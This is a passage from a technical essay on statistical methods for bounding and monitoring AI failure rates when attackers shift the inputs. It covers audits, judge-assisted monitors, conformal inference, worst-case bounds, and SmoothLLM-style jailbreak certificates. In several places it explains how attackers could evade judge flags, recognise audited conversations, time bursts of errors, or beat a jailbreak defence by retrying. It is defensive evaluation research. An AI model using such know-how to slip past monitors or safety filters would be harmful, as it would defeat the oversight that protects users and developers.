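If every conversation is equally likely to be labelled, most labels go to harmless ones. Evaluators can instead label suspicious replies more often and correct for this by dividing by π_i. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies unequal sampling to financial audits, which have the same problem. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a method that chose records by how much correcting them could change the final score typically needed substantially fewer checks than competing methods whose guarantees hold at every moment.

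The saving depends on where the failures are. For example, a set of five million replies might contain 80,000 failures (1.6%), and a judge might flag 100,000 of the replies. One evaluator labels 3,000 replies, giving every reply the same chance of being chosen. Another labels about 2,000 flagged replies and about 1,000 of the other 4.9 million, using the judge only to set each reply's chance of being chosen. The table gives the 95% margins of error in percentage points.

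| Use of 3,000 labels | Judge flags 99% of failures | Judge flags 60% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 on flagged replies, 1,000 on the rest | 0.11 | 0.49 |

With the good judge, targeting cuts the margin to a quarter. With the poor judge, it makes the margin slightly larger, because 32,000 failures are among the unflagged replies, and each failure the audit finds there counts as 4,900. Attackers who learn to avoid the judge's flags can move the evaluator from the first case to the second. Even if all 1,000 unflagged labels are clean, there could be about 14,700 failures among the unflagged replies, whereas 3,000 clean labels spread evenly across all the traffic would limit total failures to about 5,000.

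The estimate stays unbiased, but a single audit can still be far off. If 800 failures are in a region where π_i is 0.0002, about 85% of audits find none of them, and the rest greatly overstate their number. Setting a minimum probability p for every input limits this problem. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, the part of the interval that comes from the audited corrections widens in proportion to 1/p.

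Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, combine targeted labelling with betting. One of their suggested uses is deciding which language-model replies a safety classifier should let through. Their labelling rule can change as labels come in, as long as each probability stays above the minimum and depends only on the past and the current input. Wealth then changes by a factor of

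1 + λ_i (θ − A_i L_i/π_i),

where θ is the failure rate under test and λ_i is a stake small enough to keep the factor from going negative. In simulations and on real data, their method needed fewer labels than simpler labelling rules. Xu and colleagues prove its guarantee for independent inputs from one fixed distribution, which attack traffic won't provide. The random draw itself needs no such assumption, but the guarantee has to refer to the realised failure rate if it is to cover attackers.

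Targeting by topic may be safer than targeting by the judge's suspicion. Li simulated a decline in quality, confined to one topic, that a cheap judge couldn't detect. A monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when it sent 30% of items to a stronger judge. Monitors that tracked each topic separately detected the decline.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

The methods so far estimate a failure rate, but a developer may care more about being warned quickly when the rate rises. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) combines a judge, a few labels and a confidence sequence to provide this warning. Its alarm responds to a rise in failures, whereas alarms based on unlabelled inputs respond to any change in the traffic.

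Before deployment, the method computes an upper bound U_0 on the failure rate under normal conditions. Then at each time step t it does the following:

1. It takes a few labelled inputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones.
2. It estimates the current failure rate as η_t × (average of f over the unlabelled inputs) + (average of L − η_t f over the labelled inputs).
3. It averages these estimates over all steps so far and computes a lower confidence bound on the true average.
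4. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds U_0 plus a tolerance chosen by the developer.

The number η_t sets the reliance on the judge, as in PPI++, and the method chooses it from earlier data.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability that their method ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however inaccurate the judge is. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will detect a real rise, or limit how long detection takes. Most of their experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system that might lead a developer to withdraw a model.

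One experiment monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method, which uses a judge model as well as labels, raised an alarm at around step 500, and an earlier method that uses only labels did so at around step 530. Using the judge saved about 30 labels, but about 3,500 inputs arrived between the crossing and the alarm. Better judges led to earlier alarms, with averages of step 509 for the weakest of five and step 450 for GPT-4.1. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the judge and step 800 without it, and a method that used no labels never raised one.

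The theorem allows the distribution to change in any way from one step to the next, which is a much weaker condition than covariate shift. Within a step, though, the labelled and unlabelled inputs must be independent draws from the same distribution, and the paper doesn't cover attackers who react to the monitor. A developer could probably address both limitations by labelling one input chosen at random from the 16 that arrive in each step. The judge's verdicts then cancel on average for any 16 inputs, and Howard and colleagues' sequences don't require independence. The developer can't simply skip the labels in some steps, because Zhang and colleagues' version for that case needs an extra assumption about the errors of an unlabelled score.

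Averaging over the whole past also makes the monitor slow to react after a long period with few failures. If the failure rate has been 1% for 10,000 steps and attackers raise it to 11%, the running average takes about 1,100 more steps to pass 2%, even if every input is labelled.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach changes the system's outputs in response to its errors. Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels, and its usual guarantee fails when the distribution changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the size of the sets after every step. Let α be the error rate the developer is willing to accept, α_t the setting in use at step t, and err_t equal to 1 if the set missed the true label. The update is

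α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where the step size γ is a small positive number. A lower α_t produces larger sets. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a correct set raises it by 0.0005, so the two balance when one set in ten is wrong.

For any sequence of inputs and labels, Gibbs and Candès prove that

|average of err_t over T steps − α| ≤ [max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ]/(γT).

The proof first shows that α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. Summing the updates gives α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ Σ(α − err_t), and since the left-hand side is bounded, the average error approaches α as T grows.

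Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock-market volatility. Its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when coverage without the updates fell well below that. The crisis was a severe shift, but nobody had chosen the prices to defeat the predictions.

With a starting value of α_1 = 0.1, the bound is 181/T for deviations in both directions. Because α_t never falls below −γ, the total number of errors can exceed the 10% target by at most (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005, or 21. But the errors can still come in one long burst. An attacker can first send 1,800 inputs so easy that even a very small set contains the right label, which raises α_t from 0.1 to 1. The attacker can then cause 223 errors in a row before the sets grow large enough to include every label. The error rate is 11% over all 2,023 steps, close to the target, but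 100% over the last 223. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream.

The method also needs the true label after every step. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) relax this by skipping the update when there is no label and otherwise dividing it by p_t, the probability of seeing the label. The random audit uses the same weighting. On stock prices with labels for only 10% of steps, suitable step sizes kept coverage near 90%. Their long-run bound can't hold for every outcome of the draws, although they state it without qualification, because a run without labels never changes the threshold. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) gives a bound that holds with a stated probability over those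 draws.

Sparse labels make the correction much slower. If a developer labels 3,000 of five million inputs, dividing γ = 0.005 by p_t gives 8.3, so one labelled error would change α_t by several times its range. Reducing γ to 0.000003 restores the original step size, but the bound on the average deviation after five million inputs is then 181/3,000, or about six percentage points, the same as if only the labelled inputs counted.

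Adaptive conformal inference is more useful for controlling a filter than for measuring a chat assistant's failures. A filter can return both "harmful" and "harmless" and pass the message to a person, but an assistant writing a free-form reply can't return a set of every possible answer.

### Past traffic, wrong labels and visible audits

A random audit of October's traffic measures October's failure rate. Using that rate to forecast November's assumes that attackers will behave much as they did in October, and random sampling provides no evidence for that assumption.

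Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, and reviewers miss 20% of failures and wrongly mark 0.2% of acceptable replies as failures, the audit's estimate converges on 0.28%. When failures are rare, false marks can outnumber real ones. Attackers can cause underestimates by eliciting failures that reviewers tend to overlook, such as a dangerous mistake in a technical answer. A developer can have experts relabel a random part of the audited replies and use their labels to correct the reviewers' labels, just as the reviewers' labels correct the judge's, but the estimate is then subject to the experts' mistakes.

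Only future draws need to be secret. Telling an attacker which past messages were audited leaves the estimate unbiased, but leaking the random seed biases it. Selecting messages before the assistant replies also biases it if the selected ones take longer to answer or go to a different version of the model, because attackers could then recognise an audited conversation and behave well for the rest of it.

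Reviewers may be barred from reading some conversations, perhaps by a customer's contract. These conversations have zero probability of being labelled, so their failure rate is not identified, like that of inputs missing from P. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer accounts whose conversations cannot be reviewed.

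## Bounds over a set of possible input distributions

A random audit covers only inputs that have already arrived. A developer who needs a figure in advance can describe a set of distributions that future inputs might come from, and work out the highest failure rate in the set:

R_max = the largest value of R(Q) over every Q in the set.

Researchers call this distributionally robust evaluation. The bound holds if the Q that attackers choose lies in the set, even if they study the system for months before choosing it. It is hard to find a set that includes the distributions attackers choose but keeps R_max well below 100%. The derivations below assume that m(x) is the same under P and Q, so they don't cover senders with hidden purposes.

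### Limiting how much of the traffic changes

One option is to limit the total variation distance between P and Q, which *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) defines as

d = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|,

where A can be any set of inputs. (Ben-David and colleagues' d was twice as large for a given set A, but considered only some sets.) Since m(x) lies between 0 and 1,

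R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] m(x) ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)], summed only where q(x) > p(x).

The last sum equals d, so the failure rate rises by at most d. This bound does not require overlap, because prompts that P never produces also count towards d.

If attackers send a share a of all messages and everyone else's messages still follow P, then d is at most a. With attackers at 1% of traffic and an ordinary failure rate of 0.28%, the overall rate can't exceed 1.28%, whatever the attackers send. The overall rate in the earlier example was 0.88%, so this bound is fairly tight. The bound requires a reliable limit on the attackers' share. A cap on messages per account provides that limit only if attackers can't open many accounts.

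The bound is less useful for attack traffic. For the attackers in the three-group example, d is about 0.69 and the bound is 70%, compared with a true failure rate of 60%. An evaluator who compares only the group shares would estimate d at 0.40 and get a bound of 40.3%, which is below the true rate and matches the earlier figure from when the critic was given only the groups.

### Limiting how much more common an input becomes

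Another option is to assume that no input becomes more than Γ times as likely, so that q(x) ≤ Γ p(x) for every x. (Γ is a number here, not the gamma function. The earlier bound of 3B/n called the same limit B.)

To find the worst Q, start with the input that has the highest failure probability and give it as much of Q as the limit allows, which is Γ times its share of P. Then do the same for the next worst input, and continue until the shares add up to 100%. By then, the inputs used make up 1/Γ of P. Therefore

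R_max = the average of m(x) over the worst 1/Γ of P.

In finance, this kind of average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes how it equals the ordinary average when the share is all of P and approaches the single worst case as the share approaches zero.

The worst 1/Γ of P can't contain more failures than P as a whole, so

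R_max ≤ min(1, Γ R(P)).

The two sides are equal if every prompt either always fails or never fails. With a failure rate of 0.28% under P, the bound is 2.8% for Γ = 10 and 28% for Γ = 100, and it reaches 100% at about Γ = 357.

### Limiting selection within groups

The evaluator can see how common each group is in the new traffic, and a single limit on all of P ignores that information. Suppose instead that Γ limits only v(x), the relative frequency of an input within its group. Each group's failure rate is then at most min(1, Γ r(g, P)), and

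R_max ≤ Σ Q(g) min(1, Γ r(g, P)).

The table applies this to the three groups, whose shares of the attack traffic are 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Γ | Everyday requests | Sensitive topics | Borderline requests | Bound on overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2.35% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 23.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

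In the example, the model fails on 60% of the attackers' prompts, which is above the bound for Γ = 100. The bound doesn't apply to their traffic because failing prompts in the everyday group are about 590 times as common there as in ordinary traffic, which exceeds the limit of 100.

Γ has a different meaning in some papers. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, considers cases whose outcomes nobody recorded, and limits how far their odds of a bad outcome can differ from those of recorded cases with the same visible features. If p is the failure rate in the recorded cases, the highest rate in the others is

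Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

This never reaches 100% unless p does. For the three groups it gives 13.8% at Γ = 10 and 38% at Γ = 100. The lower figures come from a stronger assumption, so they aren't a better result for the same attackers. But the odds version also covers cases where the same text fails more often under Q because the senders' purposes differ.

### Estimating the worst case from labels

The bound min(1, Γ R(P)) requires only an upper limit on the overall failure rate, R(P). If 3,000 labelled inputs include no failures, the worst-case failure rate is 10% at Γ = 100 and reaches the trivial bound of 100% at Γ = 1,000.

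The version with groups needs an upper limit on each group's failure rate. If 3,000 labels contain three failures in each of the three groups, the upper limits that jointly hold with 95% confidence are about 0.35%, 3.4% and 28%. The bound at Γ = 10 then rises from 23.5% to about 32%.

A tighter bound may be possible if the evaluator can predict which inputs are more likely to fail. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, start from another way of writing the average over the worst 1/Γ of P:

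R_max = the smallest value, over all η, of η + Γ E_P[max(m(x) − η, 0)].

The best η is the failure probability that separates the worst 1/Γ of P from the rest. Suppose, for example, that every input failed at its group's average rate and Γ were 10. The worst tenth of P would then be the sensitive and borderline groups. At η = 1%, the formula gives 1% + 10 × 0.01 × 9%, or 1.9%, which is the average failure rate across those two groups.

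Nobody observes m(x), so their method estimates it:

1. Divide the labelled data into parts, and use all but one to train a model that predicts failure from some chosen attributes of the input.
2. Put the model's predictions for the remaining part into the formula.
3. Among the inputs that the model places in the worst 1/Γ, average the difference between the actual labels and the predictions, and add this to the result.
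4. Repeat with each part held back in turn, and average the results.

Step 3 corrects the predictive model much as prediction-powered inference corrects a judge. Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that the correction gives valid confidence intervals in large samples, even when the predictions improve more slowly with sample size than an ordinary average would. Their bounds on the error in finite samples grow in proportion to Γ, because a larger Γ leaves fewer labels in the worst part. At Γ = 100, only about 30 of 3,000 labels fall in that part.

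R_max depends heavily on the choice of attributes. If the attributes are just the three groups, R_max is 10%, the borderline group's failure rate, at Γ = 100, and increasing Γ further never raises it. It can't reach the attackers' 60% because the method considers only changes in how common each group is. Using the complete text as the attribute would allow for selection within groups, but the predictive model would then have to learn which wordings fail from nine failures.

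Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) warn of this difficulty in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. Predictive models tend to smooth over rare regions with many errors, so the estimate can be too low when it concerns a small part of P. Their method also needs overlap. For example, data from an emergency department provides little information about events that only occur in intensive care.

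Their method keeps the distribution of some variables fixed and allows others to change, so it limits selection within groups whose shares stay the same. Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator doesn't properly correct for errors in the cutoff η, and that the proof is wrong. The practical effect may be small, because the correct η minimises the formula, so a slight error in η changes the result very little.

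### Tests on natural shifts

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had data on 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A and used 10,000 patients to evaluate the model. They kept demographics and disease status fixed but let doctors' decisions about ordering a laboratory test change.

Hospital B had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. In the method's worst case, the ordering rate reached 23% when the selected patients made up 39% of the data, which corresponds to a Γ of about 2.6. The model's actual accuracy at Hospital B was close to the worst-case estimate for that share and within the estimate's 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, with a small Γ. Subbaswamy and colleagues could also use the test-ordering rate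 to judge how large a shift to allow for, whereas there is no comparable measure of how strongly attackers have selected their prompts.

Li, Namkoong and Xia used worst-case estimates to choose between models. In one test, four models classified satellite images by land use. On images from before 2014, three were 61% accurate, while the fourth was 59% accurate but had the lowest average loss. The worst-case estimates, made without any later images, favoured one of the other three, which was based on the image and text model CLIP. That model proved the most robust on images from 2016 to 2018, with 56% accuracy compared with 51–53% for the others. In Africa, the region where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31–33%.

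In a second test, on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, every kind of model had a prediction error on the worst 5% of patients that was up to six times its average. Linear regression did about as well on that 5% as more complex models, which was a good reason to keep using it. An evaluator could compare chat assistants in the same way, though the model that does best on naturally difficult inputs won't necessarily be the hardest to attack.

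### Where Γ could come from

All these bounds require the evaluator to supply Γ. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) explains that a similar limit can't be estimated or tested from the target data because those data contain no outcomes.

For natural shifts, evaluators can make an informed guess at Γ. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest basing it on the size of the smallest group that the system should serve well. In the warfarin data, the smallest combination of race and age over 50 made up 5% of patients, so Γ would be 20. Evaluators could also base the guess on past changes in traffic. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measured natural shifts across 192 pairs of datasets made from real user prompts, and a developer could take similar measurements from its own logs. But the size of past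 natural shifts is weak evidence of how far an attacker will shift the inputs.

Setting Γ, the limit on the odds, too low can invalidate the bound. Mansouri took loans with known repayment outcomes and hid more than half of them, in a pattern that depended on whether the borrower had repaid. The correct value of Γ was 3. With that value and an allowance for sampling error, the intervals contained the true figure in at least 19 of 20 trials for each model. Without the allowance, no interval contained the true figure for any tested Γ below 2.

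More labels of the same kind don't reduce this uncertainty. When Mansouri increased the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases in a simulation with Γ = 2, the average width of the intervals fell from 0.614 to 0.147, but the range of values compatible with unlimited data stayed at 0.095. In the loan data, however, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, in order of how much uncertainty each would remove, cut one measure of the remaining uncertainty by 61%, while a random choice cut it by 16%.

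A very large Γ is safe but may produce bounds too wide to be useful. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) includes a test in which the researchers created the selection themselves, so they could calculate the smallest valid Γ. When selection depended on age, this value exceeded 8,500, because Γ has to hold for every participant and a few had extreme ages. The resulting intervals were wider than those computed with no assumption about selection.

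An evaluator can avoid choosing Γ by reporting the smallest value at which a conclusion fails and letting readers judge whether attackers could reach it. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) describes this practice in medical and social research, and Li, Namkoong and Xia propose an equivalent threshold for the size of a subpopulation. In the three-group example, the claim that fewer than 5% of attack messages cause a failure holds only up to Γ = 5/2.35, or about 2.1. Attackers could obviously make failing prompts more than twice as common within their groups, so here the threshold is mainly useful for showing how weak the claim is.

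### Details missing from the text representation

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, replace the single limit with an estimate of how much the evaluator's representation of the text leaves out. Let h be that representation, such as an embedding or a group, r(h) the average failure rate for inputs that share it, and w(h) their average importance weight. The error of the reweighted estimate is

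E_P[(w(x) − w(h)) (m(x) − r(h))],

which is the covariance from the group formula, added up over all the groups. Lin and colleagues bound its size by

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The evaluator can estimate σ, which measures how poorly h predicts failures, and ν, which measures how uneven the visible weights are. The data doesn't determine the other three numbers. C_Y is how much of the unexplained variation in failures the missing details account for, C_D is how much more uneven the weights would be if they included those details, and ρ is how strongly the two are related.

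In the three-group example, σ is about 0.052 and ν about 2.3, so the estimate of 2.35% could be wrong by up to 11.9 percentage points times the unknown product ρC_YC_D. This range includes the attackers' 60% only if the product is at least about 4.8.

Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking the product by removing some known features and measuring their effect. They also used the bound to train models on two natural shifts, and the models did best when the assumed product was about 0.8 for one shift and 0.06 for the other. Those values served a different purpose, but an evaluator who used natural shifts as a guide would probably choose a product far below 4.8.

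Lin and colleagues' evaluation of GPT-4.1 comes closer to an adversarial shift. The labelled problems came from MATH, a set of school competition problems that the model had probably seen in training. The target problems came from MATH-Perturb, which contains altered MATH problems made to test whether models were relying on memory. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the required reasoning. The standard estimate, which adjusts only for visible differences, was too optimistic for both versions, and more so when the reasoning changed. The worst-case bound matched the true result at some value of the product, but they needed labels from MATH-Perturb to find that value.

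### Attackers who repeat one prompt

No fixed bound Γ on the importance weights is large enough for an attacker who can send any prompt repeatedly when the number of possible inputs is unlimited. If one prompt x makes up a share a of the traffic, its importance weight is a/p(x). Among K failing prompts, at least one has a probability of 1/K or less under P, so sending that one gives a weight of at least aK.

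Even the simplified two-word messages from earlier have 2^100, or about 10^30, possible forms. If one in a million causes a failure, an attacker who controls 1% of the traffic can exceed a Γ of 10^22. The bound min(1, Γ R(P)) is then 100% for any failure rate a developer could measure. If P never produces the attacker's prompt, that prompt's weight is infinite.

A small number of possible inputs keeps Γ finite but doesn't necessarily make the bound useful. If users can choose only from 20 equally common options, Γ can't exceed 20. But if one option always causes a failure, an attacker can choose it every time, so the worst-case failure rate is 100%.

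Some methods, including the Wasserstein bound, instead limit how far inputs can move, so Q can include inputs that P never produces. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested related guarantees on photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. It set the prediction threshold on 1,000 clean images and tested it on damaged versions of 49,000 others. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target under all these shifts. Methods that allowed for a shift did better, but every method got worse as the damage increased, and the evaluator had to choose an allowance that matched the expected damage.

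*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) proves a worst-case bound of this kind for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In that analysis, the largest shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. The proof covers a simplified transformer with linear attention, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a full-sized chat assistant.

### Certificates for single inputs

A guarantee can also apply to one input at a time. In randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets that label with probability p_A, then no change to the image shorter than

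σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 99%, this radius is 1.16. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows someone to change every colour value by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The mathematics doesn't depend on who chose the image or why. But the system has to estimate p_A from a finite number of noisy copies, so each estimate has a small chance of error. If that chance is one in 1,000, an attacker who submits a million images could receive up to about 1,000 false certificates.

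Studies usually report the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to some minimum radius. That share is an average over P. If it is 70%, an attacker can start from the other 30%, or from an image unlike any in the test set. A developer can calculate a certificate for each new image, but it only guarantees that similar images get the same label, which may be wrong.

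A formal proof that the output for a particular input obeys the safety rule would be much more useful. If the system can produce such proofs for some inputs, every failure must be among the others, so

R(Q) ≤ the share of inputs from Q without a proof.

The evaluator can measure the share of new inputs that have a proof without human labels. If 90% of ordinary inputs have a proof but only 5% of attack inputs do, the failure rate is at most 10% for ordinary traffic and 95% for attack traffic. The bound remains valid under attack, but attackers can make it useless by sending inputs without proofs, unless the system refuses to answer those.

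### How far certificates reach for language models

Randomised smoothing doesn't carry over directly to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that a language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and that adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to a token has no clear meaning.

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters instead. It makes N altered copies of the prompt, gets a reply to each, and goes by the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence succeeds as

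Σ C(N, t) s^t (1 − s)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and s is the probability that an altered copy doesn't produce a jailbreak. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if s is 80%, but only 37% of the time if s is 40%. Even 99.4% may be too low against a persistent attacker. If each attempt uses new random changes, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 47%.

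The certificate's value of s comes from assuming that the attack adds a string of characters to a request, and that the string stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. Image certificates, by contrast, hold for any change within the radius. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests with an attack that optimises such strings and another that rewords the request, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed.

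*Towards Realistic Guarantees* assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and uses data on known attacks to obtain the bound. This is more realistic than assuming the attack always fails, but a figure measured on known attacks may not hold for a new one. An attacker can make ε much larger by writing a prompt that still works with a few spelling mistakes.

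Stronger guarantees are possible for rules that a program can check. Suppose an assistant can make payments and must never transfer more than $100 at a time. A program that inspects every transfer and blocks larger ones enforces this limit for any prompt, as long as the assistant has no other way to send money. A rule against helping with fraud is much harder to enforce this way, because nobody has a formal definition that separates a fraudulent email from a realistic training example.

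## Accuracy guarantees that rely on abstention

If a system has to answer every input, an attacker who finds one mistake can make it fail every time. Letting the system decline some inputs makes much stronger guarantees possible. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner with labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q can make few errors on Q, whatever Q is, and still abstain on few inputs from P. The result covers classifiers with two labels, such as a filter that marks prompts as harmful or harmless.

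### The definition and the rate

The learner produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs to classify, and abstains on every input outside S. If f(x) is the true label, the two rates to keep low are

err_Q = Pr_Q(x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) and abs_P = Pr_P(x is not in S).

PQ learning, as Goldwasser and colleagues define it, requires err_Q + abs_P ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P and Q and every f in a known class C of rules. A learner could keep the error rate at zero by abstaining on everything, or the abstention rate at zero by never abstaining, so the definition bounds their sum. It limits abstentions under P rather than Q because the learner may have to abstain on every input from Q if they are all unlike any in P.

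The amount of data required depends on d, the VC dimension of C, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in C can label in every possible way. For rules that give label 1 inside an interval on a line and 0 outside it, d is 2. An interval can contain both, either or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both rates are at most

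ε* = √[(2d/n) log₂(2n)] + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This version measures errors on the unlabelled batch itself and abstentions on a fresh sample from P. A similar bound with larger constants covers later inputs from the same Q.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, ε* shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), whereas the error in learning without a shift shrinks in proportion to d/n. Halving ε* therefore takes about four times as many labels instead of twice as many. For some classes, no learner can do better than √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. For intervals, with 3,000 labels and δ at 5%, ε* is about 13%.

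### Searching for disagreements

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h from C that fits all the labelled inputs.
2. Among the classifiers in C that also fit all the labelled inputs, find the one that disagrees with h on the most unlabelled inputs still in S.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, remove from S every input on which they disagree, and repeat step 2.
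4. Otherwise stop, and use h on the inputs that remain in S.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm carries out step 2 by training a classifier. It gives each remaining unlabelled input the opposite of h's label and counts each labelled input n + 1 times, so that one mistake on a labelled input outweighs any gain on the batch.

Errors are rare because the true rule f is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on inputs in S that made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm would not have stopped. Abstentions under P are rare because S contains every labelled input. The region outside S therefore contains none of the n labelled inputs and probably has low probability under P, as in the 3/n rule. The bound is looser here because the algorithm chooses the region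 after seeing the data.

Rosenfeld and Garg's critic also searches for disagreement, but they had to assume that it disagrees with the model at least as much as the true labels do. Here, that condition follows from assuming that C contains the true rule and that the search covers all of C.

### Intervals on a line

Suppose each input is a number whose true label is 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. The labelled inputs are 42, 50 and 58 with label 1, and 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90 with label 0, so the interval must start between 30 and 42 and end between 58 and 70. Let the classifier h predict 1 from 42 to 58 and 0 elsewhere. If the interval starts at 33, an attacker can send 35 repeatedly, and h will be wrong every time.

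If these messages make up 40% of the batch, the algorithm can find another interval, such as 31 to 58, that fits the labels but disagrees with h about the number 35. It then abstains on that number, and the attacker causes no errors. If the messages make up only 1% of the batch and ε is 5%, the algorithm may answer all of them wrongly and still stay within its limit.

The labelled sample might contain no 1s, as when a developer's test finds no failures. The true interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring labelled inputs or beyond the outermost ones, but the learner doesn't know where. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest abstaining in every gap that holds more than k unlabelled inputs and predicting 0 everywhere else. This causes at most k errors, because the interval fits inside a single gap. Without the unlabelled batch, the learner could not tell which gaps an attacker was using.

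The same example roughly explains the square root. If the batch contains n inputs, fewer than n/k gaps can hold more than k of them. A typical gap has a probability of about 1/n under P, so abstaining on those gaps gives an abstention rate of about 1/k under P. Errors are at most k/n of the batch. The two rates are equal when k = √n. For n = 3,000, k is about 55 and both rates are about 1.8%. Attackers can raise the abstention rate by a logarithmic factor by concentrating on the widest gaps.

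### What attackers can still do

The earlier impossibility theorems do not apply because they require an answer for every input. In Ben-David and colleagues' example of odd- and even-numbered points, the two candidate rules agree on every labelled input and disagree on every target input. If C contains both rules, the algorithm avoids errors only by abstaining on all of Q.

Attackers can thus force abstentions, up to the limit

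abs_Q ≤ abs_P + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. To see why, imagine producing each input from Q by drawing one from P and replacing it with probability TV(P, Q). The learner then abstains on at most the share abs_P that it would have declined anyway, plus the replaced inputs. If attackers send 1% of messages and all other messages follow P, abstentions rise by at most one percentage point. For the attack traffic in the three-group example, TV is about 0.69, so the system might decline more than two-thirds of it.

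An adversary also has limited power to make the learner abstain on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the labelled data, the true rule, h, and the algorithm's code. The adversary sees n inputs drawn from P and can replace any number of them with anything. The error bound ε* still holds on the resulting batch, and the learner abstains on at most ε*n of the inputs the adversary left unchanged.

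An experiment with classifiers trained on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters illustrates why the batch matters. A simulated attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. The copies made up half the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides whether to abstain on each image without using the rest of the batch, had a reported error rate of 76.78%. This figure probably covers only the copies, because SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary letters, which makes 76.78% too high for the whole test set. On a natural shift, in which half the letters were upper-case, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.81%, and it abstained on 45.89% of images.

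A simpler algorithm related to Rejectron trained a classifier to distinguish the labelled images from those in the test batch, and abstained on images that clearly came from the batch. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on the test set and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. In practice, an evaluator would have to choose that threshold without labels from Q. Thousands of nearly identical images are also probably easier to detect than more varied adversarial inputs.

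### Faster algorithms

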